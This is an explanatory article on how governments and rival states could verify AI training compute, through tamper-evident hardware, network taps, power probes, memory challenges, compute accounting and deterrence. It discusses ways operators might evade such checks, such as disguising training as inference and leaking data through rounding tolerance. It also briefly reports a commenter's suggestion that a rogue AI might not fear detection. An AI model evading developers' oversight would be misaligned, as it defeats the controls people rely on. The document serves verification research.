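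Adding the components to existing machines would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years, if the components were easy to fit to current hardware. The budget includes 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure.

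The published prototypes cover only parts of this design. By 2025, a flexHEG prototype had measured power use at high resolution. A hardware team listed in the PL Network directory reports that it has demonstrated tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies locally and has raised philanthropic seed funding. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h on LessWrong. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers described using commercially available products to test a tamper response that destroys a GPU. No complete system appears close to running on a frontier training cluster.

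A cheaper alternative is to treat the whole building as the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending today's piecemeal attestation to a whole data centre and combining it with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could check. This would be easier to maintain than thousands of sealed boxes, but an intruder would have to defeat only one large perimeter instead of many small ones.

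### Can rival states trust the box?

Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably break into today's best enclosures. When they wrote, four devices had the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. For a large training run, the important question is how hard it is to open each additional enclosure without leaving a trace, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate. Secretly opening thousands of enclosures would be far harder than opening one in a laboratory, so the risk of break-ins is a stronger objection to a rule that could be broken with a few hundred chips than to one that would take thousands.

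Cankaya and colleagues raise a different objection, citing a survey of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A hidden flaw in a guarantee processor could also not be patched after deployment. Publishing the design and using several manufacturers would help, but two rival governments would still have to agree that the finished chips matched the design.

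False alarms are especially damaging in a tamper-responsive system. If one enclosure in 10,000 triggered by mistake each day, the example cluster would lose a chip a day, and each loss could interrupt the run. Petrie and Aarne have no measured false-alarm rate. For rules that only concern past work, it is probably sensible to leave out the self-destruct mechanism.

### Recording the traffic at the data centre's edge

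A network tap copies or intercepts the data on a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids modifying the AI chips and servers. Suppose a model answers a customer's question. The check would work as follows:

1. The tap hashes the packets of data that carry the question and the answer, and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover stores the packets, along with a record of which questions and answers each hash covers.
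3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the prover to produce the data behind them.
4. A secure audit environment confirms that the data gives the same hashes, then reruns the model to see whether that question leads to that answer.

Each hash commits the prover to one version of the conversation without revealing it to the verifier. The prover can't replace the conversation afterwards, because any other data would give a different hash. The prover also doesn't know in advance which hashes the verifier will choose, so it has to keep accurate records for all of them.

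Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap also evens out the timing of packets and overwrites the parts of their headers that could hide a message. It uses random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose them. The main advantage over flexHEG is that it is much easier for two governments to agree that a piece of glass only splits light than to agree that a processor has no hidden flaws.

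The audit environment is more complicated because it has to run large models on the prover's confidential data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes putting it inside the prover's facility, with no outside connections except a few controlled links. Each side brings a simple computer it trusts to supervise the work, and a result leaves only after both computers have produced the same one. Ordinary, untrusted GPUs can do the heavy calculation because the supervising computers withhold the prover's claimed answer from them. The verifier can also recheck old records with improved software, so a prover that wanted to cheat would have to anticipate future checks as well as current ones.

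### Costs and gaps at the edge

These taps are cheap because relatively little data crosses the edge of an AI data centre. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their upfront cost below 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Storage adds to this cost, since Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the prover would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, still less than 1% of the cost of such a site. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead.

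Hashing every packet separately would also create a privacy problem, because the verifier could guess the contents of a very short message and check the guess against the hash. Cankaya and colleagues propose preventing this by having each hash cover many packets, perhaps 100. Larger groups also save storage, but the audit environment must recompute more for each hash it checks.

The components exist, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades, but the combined device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a wider field that is developing building blocks and pilots for verification.

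Edge taps are meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving a cluster, not to prevent the work itself. An operator who had secretly trained the example model would have to move 200 gigabytes of weights past the taps. But the audit has to allow for small rounding differences when it reruns a model, and an operator could use this tolerance to hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move the example model in about 11 hours. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage, and it already works for much inference software under fixed conditions.

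*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a demanding standard for such schemes. To be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training, its author would want either recomputation that reduces the hidden capacity to below 0.01% or one of two strict checks on the chips' memory and workload. The paper reports no known prototype that reaches these levels. Cankaya and colleagues' 0.1 bits is roughly 0.5% of the most a token could carry, which is about fifty times the 0.01% threshold if the two percentages measure the same thing.

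Some results are also valuable even when very small. A developer might only need to learn which of two training methods worked better, which takes one bit. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't stop leaks of this size and would combine the taps with checks on how busy the chips are.

The taps also achieve little if data can leave the building some other way, for instance by radio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections could give the defender the advantage, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. But the operator would have to accept a foreign government's inspectors in its most sensitive buildings.

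### Why training is harder to cover

When a cluster serves customers, its outside traffic is a fairly good record of its work. The traffic includes every question and answer, and the audit environment can rerun any question separately in seconds. The monitored area can be as small as a few hundred chips, because a group of that size can answer questions on its own.

A training run exchanges very little data with the outside. The example's 15 trillion tokens would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, or 27 megabytes a second over 26 days, and the finished weights are only 200 gigabytes. The hashes at the edge would commit the prover to that text and those weights but would not cover the 940,000 steps in between, so the same traffic could come from a run that went through the text once or three times. To tell these apart, the audit environment would have to repeat parts of the training,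 which requires checkpoints that never crossed the edge.

Taps inside the data centre could record the exchanges between chips at each step, but they would have to handle far more data than taps on outgoing traffic. The links of a single H100 can carry 900 gigabytes a second, more than 20 times the outgoing traffic that Cankaya and colleagues calculate for their site of 100,000 GPUs. They expect that taps on internal links would have to be introduced gradually. Random sampling would reduce the amount of data, but the verifier would still need enough samples to connect what it recorded to a particular step of the run.

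Starting with inference makes sense as engineering, but it leaves the compute thresholds in current law unchecked because they depend on training. In the meantime, taps could support the narrower claim that a cluster declared as serving customers was actually doing so.

### Measuring power from outside the chip

The external power probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used is the most fully tested of these methods, and the least detailed. They clamped a current sensor around the cables supplying one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second, in five-second traces. NVIDIA's driver telemetry provides more kinds of readings, but far less often, and through software that the operator controls.

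The main collection has 930 traces: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work or an idle GPU. The AI traces come from 17 open-weight models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. A classifier sorted the traces into the three groups with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

Training is recognizable mainly by the parameter update at the end of each step. The chip spends most of the update moving data to and from memory, so it draws less power than during the preceding calculations. Nearly all of the useful signal changes slowly by electronic standards. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell to about 95%, which suggests that a working system could use much simpler electronics.

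They then recorded 680 more traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. The ranges below show how much detection varied between models.

| | Classifier had seen no disguises | Classifier had seen the other three disguises | Classifier had seen all four, but not this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| The hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
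| The hardest disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The system had more trouble with an unfamiliar disguise than with an unfamiliar model. The added rule looks for a brief trace of the parameter update within a recording that otherwise resembles inference. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after studying the hardest disguise, so the 98% doesn't show how well the system would handle an uncatalogued one. Even successful evasion would reduce training speed by the 28–69% mentioned earlier.

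The rule also raised the false-alarm rate, by up to 2.5 percentage points on recordings not used to set it. In a data centre where 9,900 chips are doing permitted work, the maximum increase would add about 250 false alarms each time the verifier checked every chip, and a check takes five seconds. As with driver telemetry, the verifier would have to combine several alarms before acting.

All of these results come from one GPU. The test left out training across several chips and reinforcement learning. Its inference traces covered only prompt processing, not the slower, token-by-token generation of an answer, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Most of the non-AI work consisted of single operations such as sorting or copying data, which may be easier to classify than a complete scientific program. Gargiulo and Kulp are somewhat encouraged by the telemetry classifier's success on unfamiliar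 GPU models, but a power probe still needs to be tested on such models.

Gargiulo and Kulp don't estimate the cost of equipping a data centre. Fitting a probe to every chip in the example run would take 10,000 probes, each on a cable inside a server. The probes would need protection against tampering, and probably inspectors permanently on site. Fitting them to a random sample of chips would be cheaper, but the operator would know which chips had them.

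A physical probe gives the verifier a reading that the operator can't change by editing software. The operator would have to change the work itself or physically interfere with the probe. The reading can't supply a FLOP total, identify the training data or link a chip to a particular model, so it would be most useful for testing a simple declaration. If the operator says a chip is serving customers but its power draw repeatedly looks like training, the verifier has a reason to demand the records for that chip.

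## Showing that no undeclared training took place

A power probe can detect undeclared training on a chip that the operator declared as serving customers. But finding none on that chip gives the verifier no evidence about chips without a probe, including any in undeclared buildings.

Most of the checks described so far support claims such as "this run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP". Verifying a limit on training also requires showing that no other run took place, which is much harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces the same problem when it checks that a state's nuclear declaration is complete as well as correct.

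Even a hook that works perfectly on declared work only helps check that what the developer declared is correct. It can't rule out undeclared training, because the records of the example run would look the same if the developer also owned a cluster with no hooks.

### What a complete check has to cover

Baker and colleagues build on the nuclear agency's distinction and divide verification into four tasks:

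1. Confirm that declared work happened as the developer described it.
2. Confirm that the declared work complied with the rule, for instance by testing the model.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rule.

A verifier that completes all four tasks can conclude that no large-scale violation took place. But a developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so making training records more secure adds little if a hidden data centre would still go unnoticed.

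A developer could also split undeclared training between known and hidden data centres, much as it could split a run among cloud providers. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the detection threshold for each type of site. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier might look for 5 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work in known data centres and the same amount in hidden ones.

Some rules can be verified without showing that no undeclared training took place. If a rule only requires a developer to run a certain workload, the verifier only has to confirm that the workload ran. For a cap on how many chips a company may own, the verifier has to find all the chips but doesn't need to know how they are used. A cap on training compute is more demanding, although the verifier doesn't need to know exactly what the chips outside the declared training runs were doing if it can establish that they weren't training.

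### Accounting for every chip-hour

The main proposal for known data centres is compute accounting. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, guarantee processors issue signed receipts for everything the chips do. The developer then uses the receipts to show that none of this work contributed to a forbidden run, and that the work used the data centre's full capacity, leaving none for another run.

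A company that uses its chips for scientific simulations could use the same method to prove that the chips did no AI work in a given month. The processors would also confirm when a chip was idle or offline.

A verifier could in principle account for electricity, data or staff instead of chips. Baker and colleagues prefer chips because the hardware is fairly specialised and takes up a lot of space. Electricity has too many other uses, and datasets and algorithms are easy to hide.

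In a 30-day month, the declared run explains 6.25 million of the example cluster's 7.2 million chip-hours. At the same speed, the remaining 0.95 million could supply

0.95 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is enough to train a model with 15 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens. The developer could instead train the example model on another 2.3 trillion tokens, which would take it past the EU threshold. If the same number of hours went unexplained every month, they would add up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the verifier would have to keep a running total from month to month.

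Ordinary idle time may explain much of the gap. If the example run were interrupted as often as Meta's training of Llama 3, it would have about 125 interruptions. If each stopped the whole cluster for half an hour, together they would account for 625,000 chip-hours, or two-thirds of the gap. A cluster that serves customers may have even more idle time, because demand rises and falls during the day. The operator's scheduler would record all this, but the operator can edit those records, so the verifier needs other evidence that the chips were idle.

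### Errors in the accounts

Even for declared work, the developer's figure may not match what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Chips often repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. The developer has done nothing wrong, but a verifier reading the chips' counters would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP that the declaration doesn't explain.

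Baker and colleagues outline three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The simplest is to count the hours in which chips were active and assume that the declared program ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation).

This calculation is very sensitive to the assumed utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50% but the example run achieved 40%, the declaration accounts for only 5 million chip-hours, and an honest developer can't explain 1.25 million hours it used. If the verifier assumes 40% but the run achieved 50%, the run needed only 5 million hours. The developer then has 1.25 million hours to spare, enough for about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training at the higher rate. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilisation achieved on similar clusters, and helping developers to reach it,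 perhaps with compensation.

Alternatively, the verifier could estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power draw. But the energy used per operation depends on factors such as number format, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. The remaining option is to compare each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with what the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a developer could produce the expected pattern while using fewer chip-hours than it claimed.

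A small percentage error also matters more at a large site. On 10,000 chips, a 5% error could hide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month, a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. On 100,000 chips, the same error could hide ten times as much, and the total would reach about 10^25 FLOP in two months. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

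Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, with a timescale of less than a year. Ansari says the version with guarantee processors still requires research and development. The difference is reasonable because Scher and Thiergart had in mind rerunning parts of the work and classifying the rest, which doesn't require a new processor beside every chip.

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya objects to relying on totals at all, expecting that a model's total FLOP, or the division of compute between training and inference, would be too coarse to expose covert development. Cankaya instead wants evidence that identifies every individual pass through a model. This seems right for rules on which models a company may run and for what purpose, but less convincing for a compute cap, which limits a total.

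### Timed challenges

An idle chip produces no work for a verifier to check. The verifier could instead give the chip a task that needs most of its capacity and time the response. If the chip is also doing undeclared work, the response should arrive late.

Monfared and colleagues tested this idea for the least trusting case, in which the operator may have modified both the host computer and the GPU's firmware. The verifier sends a fresh random puzzle each time, so the GPU can't prepare the answer in advance. They built four kinds of test:

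- **Hash puzzle.** The GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target, using a hash function that needs a lot of memory.
- **Sequential puzzle.** The GPU squares a very large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain.
- **Matrix puzzle.** The GPU multiplies large matrices until a hash of the result meets a target. This occupies the tensor cores.
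- **Memory test.** The GPU stores a large block of random data and, at unpredictable moments, has to compute a hash that depends on scattered parts of it.

The verifier can check the answers without repeating the work. For the matrix puzzle, it multiplies the matrices by random vectors, which takes far less arithmetic. After five rounds, its chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 1 in 32.

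To see whether the tests could detect other work on a GPU, the researchers ran language models on it at the same time. On a T4, an older and smaller data-centre chip, a model using 2 GB of memory slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one using 9 GB slowed it more. The sequential puzzle's timing was much more predictable, and the other models affected it too. On an H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

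The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 GB of random data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A delay was also visible when a model with 72 billion parameters left too little GPU memory for all the test data.

| Test | Power use | Effect on other work | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, sequential and matrix puzzles | Clearly higher, because they run continuously | Noticeably slower | Significant |
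| Memory test | Almost unchanged | Almost none | Very large by design |

The hash and matrix puzzles also need many repetitions. Both depend on lucky guesses, so the standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as its average. Averaging over *n* puzzles reduces this variation to 1/√*n* of the average solving time, or 22% for 20 puzzles and 5% for 400. A verifier looking for a 10% slowdown would therefore need several hundred answers from each chip.

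Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators, "not designed to deliver cryptographic proof of correct execution". They didn't set thresholds for particular chips or measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss hidden work. They used only a trained model answering questions as the competing work, so they didn't test whether a puzzle would detect training. They also studied one GPU at a time.

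A verifier also can't easily be sure which chip produced an answer. Monfared and colleagues suggest using the small rounding differences between types of GPU as a fingerprint. This can distinguish an H100 from another model but not from a second H100, and they accept that a worker could pass the task to an identical chip. That may be fine for a customer checking that it gets the hardware it pays for, but it is a serious gap when the verifier wants to know whether a particular chip was free, because an operator with spare chips of the same type could use one in place of another.

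The puzzles make most sense for chips that the operator declares idle, since permitted work would also delay the answers. Even then, they waste electricity. Running an H100 at its full 700 watts for each of the example's 950,000 spare chip-hours would take about 665 megawatt-hours. Switching the chips off would be simpler, and a verifier can confirm it from the site's power and cooling.

### Filling the memory

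Training needs memory as well as arithmetic, so a verifier could try to prevent it by keeping a chip's memory full. A research note on LessWrong, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, describes such a scheme for a chip that is supposed to be idle. The chip fills its memory with data that would take a long time to regenerate. The verifier then repeatedly requests calculations that depend on the data, with short deadlines. A chip that had deleted much of the data to make room for other work would answer too late.

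The scheme works only under several conditions:

- The data must fill nearly all of the memory.
- The requests must follow one another so closely that the chip has no time for anything else.
- Neither the host's disk nor its CPU can be fast enough to help with the answers.

Monfared and colleagues' test occupies 60 GB of memory, which would leave about 20 GB free on a standard H100. Across 10,000 chips, that adds up to 200 terabytes, a thousand times the size of the example model's weights. Their random checks were up to two minutes apart, so the processor was free most of the time. The test therefore constrains a large model running on a single chip but doesn't rule out training spread across a cluster.

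The note's author doubts that an H100 would meet the CPU condition. Replacing the proposed calculation with a matrix multiplication, at which GPUs have a bigger advantage, might help. Nobody had tried the scheme on real hardware when the author wrote the note, and the analysis ignores communication between GPUs.

A verifier would more often want to allow some work, such as running an approved chatbot, and exclude everything else. The note also outlines a method for this, but the cryptographic techniques it relies on would add enormous overhead. The author doubts that such a scheme is needed, since two governments could put the GPUs in a neutral place and have technicians from both sides set them up together.

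Cankaya uses memory challenges only as an optional second source of evidence alongside network taps. The design assumes guards, inspections and a physically isolated cluster, which would also make it harder for outside machines to help answer the challenges. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead proposes limiting how much unexplained information can leave the cluster, so that the results of undeclared work would be difficult to use elsewhere.

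### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

All of these methods start from a list of chips. Compute accounting can show that the listed chips were fully occupied, and a timed challenge can test a chip the verifier can reach, but neither helps with a chip missing from the list.

The layers of the software stack have the same limit, though some contribute more than others within a known data centre. The framework and compiler can only describe declared work, which the verifier subtracts from total capacity. The scheduler supplies the chip-hours and is fairly reliable when an independent cloud provider runs it. Telemetry and power probes can expose training on chips declared as doing something else. Firmware could contribute the most, because it could certify every workload.

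Licensing is the main exception to the need for a list of chips. A chip with a lock that stops it working without a valid licence would be of little use in a hidden data centre. But this works only while the lock resists tampering, and only for chips made or updated with it, so millions of older chips would still work without a licence.

To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until their destruction and checking the location and owner of a random sample. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 10,000 chips were missing out of 2 million, 600 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of finding a hidden cluster of 800 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, the verifier would need about 7,500 checks. These numbers look manageable, but the calculation holds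 only if the manufacturer's list is complete and the verifier can distinguish a hidden chip from one that broke and was scrapped. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator could use guarantee processors to prove that all the chips it bought for an individual data centre are connected there and that none have gone elsewhere. Rules on where chips may operate would give the verifier a further reason to ask for this proof.

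People may be the most likely to reveal a hidden data centre, since it needs builders, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and power, and researchers to use it. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and many of a company's employees, so that the company can't tell which of them reported something. They also list interviews and national intelligence work, which doesn't need the other side's permission.

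These methods need no new hardware, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that restricts undeclared training to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI could reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

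## Who would control the checks and how secure they must be

A check that is secure enough for domestic regulation may be too weak for a treaty. A state can restrict undeclared training to a small, loyal group more easily than a company can, because a company's staff can resign or report the company to the regulator. Dozens of employees took part when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests, which Petrie and Aarne describe as one of the larger known deceptions of its kind. A government can assign hundreds of specialists to undeclared training and prosecute anyone who talks about it.

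The two settings also call for different parties to control the checks. A US regulator could rely on NVIDIA to sign trustworthy firmware, but a Chinese verifier probably wouldn't, and a Chinese company might suspect that the firmware gave the US government control of its chips.

### What counts as secure enough

Petrie and Aarne don't ask for an unbreakable system. Their standard is that evasion should cost more than it gains for most actors in most circumstances. How much security that takes depends on the opponent:

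| Setting | Opponent | People it might use | What the check has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that wants to stay hidden | A few trusted employees | Make evasion riskier than compliance |
| Checking a treaty | A state that wants to stay hidden | Hundreds of specialists | Leave evidence of large-scale tampering |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Thousands of specialists | Disable the chips before the state can remove the lock |

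The last setting is the hardest because a state that has openly abandoned a treaty no longer cares about leaving evidence. It can also learn from its first attempts and apply a successful method to every chip it owns.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, which Ansari points to, are a better precedent for imperfect but useful verification than the Biological Weapons Convention, which Petrie and Aarne cite. Under the safeguards, inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible as long as tampering leaves evidence that they can find later. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system, although Petrie and Aarne refer to its impromptu inspections, and because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

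Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. Companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software and in the rules, and existing protections such as secure boot can in principle handle such attacks. Non-state groups could also physically attack some chips. States have the best laboratories, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one.

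How practical it is to alter chips one by one depends on how long each takes. If a specialist needed a day per chip, a team of 200 could alter the example run's 10,000 chips in 50 working days. If each chip took a month, the same team would need more than four years. Ansari is more worried about a state tampering with a chip's design or manufacture, because a single change would affect every copy. Petrie and Aarne share this concern, and note that the states under inspection might help design the hardware used to inspect them.

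### The checks that treaties need most are the least ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at two levels because they exist in a simple form but not a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, locating chips by signal delay |
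| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP meters on chips, proofs of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

For domestic regulation, Ansari relies mainly on the first two rows. The regulator has legal power over cloud providers, which already hold most of the records it needs. For a multilateral treaty, Ansari's core list is FLOP meters, proofs of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment. The first four still need research and development. The last two are at least partly usable today, but neither is a check in the software stack.

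These ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and accepts that secret work by companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. Two of the assessments already look dated. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, a gap that Rahman and Tajdari's experiments partly fill. Ansari also says the central limitation of using NVIDIA's trusted execution environments to attest workloads is that they don't support several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA's version already supported eight. The main finding still holds, because neither change produces a tamper-resistant meter or a practical proof of training.

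This gap is more serious because time is short. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. Work begun in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari's scenarios are rough, but in them this leverage erodes by about 2032 at the earliest and 2036 at the latest, which leaves little time for delay.

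Ansari concludes that governments should fund the missing mechanisms rather than pass laws that assume they exist. Domestic rules and common standards for chip registries could come first. This order makes sense, though success at home would be little evidence that the same checks could withstand a rival state.

### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

Cankaya, whose design for checks between rival states uses network taps and random audits, argues that the defender's task is easier than it first appears. An open attacker can keep trying until something works. A cheater that has to stay hidden, which cryptographers call a covert adversary, loses as soon as one attempt is exposed. Such a cheater is deterred if

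chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

A verifier doesn't need to catch every violation to deter a company. If a secret training run were worth $500 million to the company and exposure would cost it $2 billion, any chance of detection above 25% should be enough.

The argument has four premises, and they aren't equally secure.

First, the cheater must want to stay hidden. That is usually true of a company and of a state that benefits from a treaty, but it stops being true when a state decides to leave it. A commenter on Cankaya's post suggested that an AI system acting against its developer's wishes might also be an exception, because it might not care about the consequences of being caught.

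Second, the checks must have a good chance of finding a violation. Repeating them raises that chance. A check with a 10% chance of success each month has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three months and 72% in a year. The example run lasts only 26 days, so the verifier would need stored records that it could keep checking after the run ended.

The calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the cheater. But a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practice evading it in private, and a method that worked once might then work every month. Cankaya proposes using several different kinds of check, so that the cheater has to defeat all of them on every attempt. This makes cheating considerably harder, but a state would attempt it only after practicing successfully.

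Third, the penalty for being caught must outweigh the gain from cheating. Even certain detection wouldn't deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage worth more to it than anything sanctions could take away. Punishment must also come before the cheater can use what it has gained. A legislature can raise the fine for a company, but nobody has that power over states, which makes this the weakest premise for a treaty.

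Fourth, an alarm has to lead to punishment.

### When a false alarm becomes an excuse

Several readers of Cankaya's draft objected to the fourth premise. If honest operators regularly set off alarms, a cheater can blame a fault, and the verifier may gradually learn to ignore warnings. The cheater then only needs its alarms to look like the usual false ones.

The condition for deterrence therefore needs another term:

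chance of an alarm × chance that the verifier attributes it to cheating × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

In the data centre with 100 covert chips described earlier, about three in four alarms from the driver's readings were false. Suppose investigators could not tell true alarms from false ones, and blamed cheating for only a quarter of the alarms caused by genuine violations. A 72% chance of an alarm would then mean an 18% chance of punishment, which is below the 25% needed to deter the company in the example.

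Cankaya accepts that a verifier that treated every technical fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its normal faults look like, then agreeing on a limit to their number. If the faults exceeded that limit, the prover would have to disclose more and more until both sides could establish whether the cause was an error or a deliberate act.

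Such a limit would help against large violations. If an honest cluster produced an average of 100 unexplained mismatches a month, and they occurred independently, the total would rarely exceed 130. A cheater who caused hundreds more would stand out, but one who caused 30 might not. The limit would also have to fall as the system improved and honest operators produced fewer mismatches, or a cheater could cause more of them without exceeding it.

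One critic replied that the rate of false alarms depends on the detector, so no procedure can give more certainty than the evidence supports. This is correct for a coarse reading such as power draw, but less so when the prover has committed to detailed records. An investigator can then repeat a disputed calculation or ask for the records around it, which should still be consistent if the cause was a random hardware fault. Cankaya's design depends on this second stage of evidence, but the investigation procedure is still one of its least developed parts.

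### Can two rivals rely on the same processor?

Even a perfect procedure needs equipment that both sides trust. Petrie and Aarne would rely on the guarantee processor, whose published design both sides could inspect. They would also consider building it from chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. These chips have a more uniform structure, which may make them easier to check, and changing their layout would make many hidden modifications useless.

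Cankaya recommends that researchers give this goal a much lower priority. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that someone who controls manufacturing can compromise a chip in a way that is very hard to detect, even under a microscope. A commenter objected that tests of the chip's output should reveal that attack, but conceded that attackers would think of others.

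Cankaya would instead have each side bring its own processor and release a result only when the two processors' outputs match, as in the audit environment described earlier. The processors should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because a shared flaw could make both outputs wrong.

Petrie and Aarne partly agree with Cankaya, since they also suggest fitting several processors from different makers and comparing their results. But they would seal those processors in with the AI chip, where the processors could stop it from working. Cankaya's processors only examine records, so neither government has to give the other's equipment control over its data centre.

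For checking past work between rivals, Cankaya has the stronger case, because each government can trust its own computer more easily than both can trust a shared one. However, the approach can't enforce a limit on future work, and it still requires some trust. One commenter pointed out that two governments would still need a reliable way to track chips, because otherwise either could build a data centre without monitoring equipment. Cankaya agreed and left the problem outside the design.

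### Who may change the rules

AI development changes quickly, so somebody has to be able to update the checks. On most devices, whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can do this alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The number of signatures required could depend on the importance of the change. A new limit within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while a new version of the whole system might need a larger majority.

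The choice of *k* determines who can impose a rule and who can block one. If *k* parties must agree, then

number of parties that can block an update = *n* − *k* + 1.

If an update needs signatures from three of five governments, any three can impose it and any three can block it. If all five must sign, no government has to accept a rule it dislikes, but any one of them can block a fix for a security flaw. With only two rivals, either one signature is enough and each can change the system alone, or both must sign and each has a veto.

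Approving an update doesn't guarantee that anyone installs it. Voluntary installation is enough when the processor only certifies past work, because the certificate shows which version of the rules the processor used. To enforce a new rule, Petrie and Aarne would use periodic operating licences that require a minimum software version. An operator with a three-month licence could ignore an unwelcome update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work, especially at sites with no internet connection.

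Governments might also fear that the other parties would vote to shut down their chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest a permanent minimum, under which a chip could run at reduced speed whatever the others decided. A higher minimum would protect governments better but weaken enforcement. Nobody could repair a security flaw in the permanent version without the operator's cooperation.

Shared control of this kind has not been tested. Ansari found no prototype of a related proposal to require several governments' approval for each large training run, and listed unanswered questions about who would hold the keys and what would happen if one government didn't reply.

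### Backdoors and kill switches

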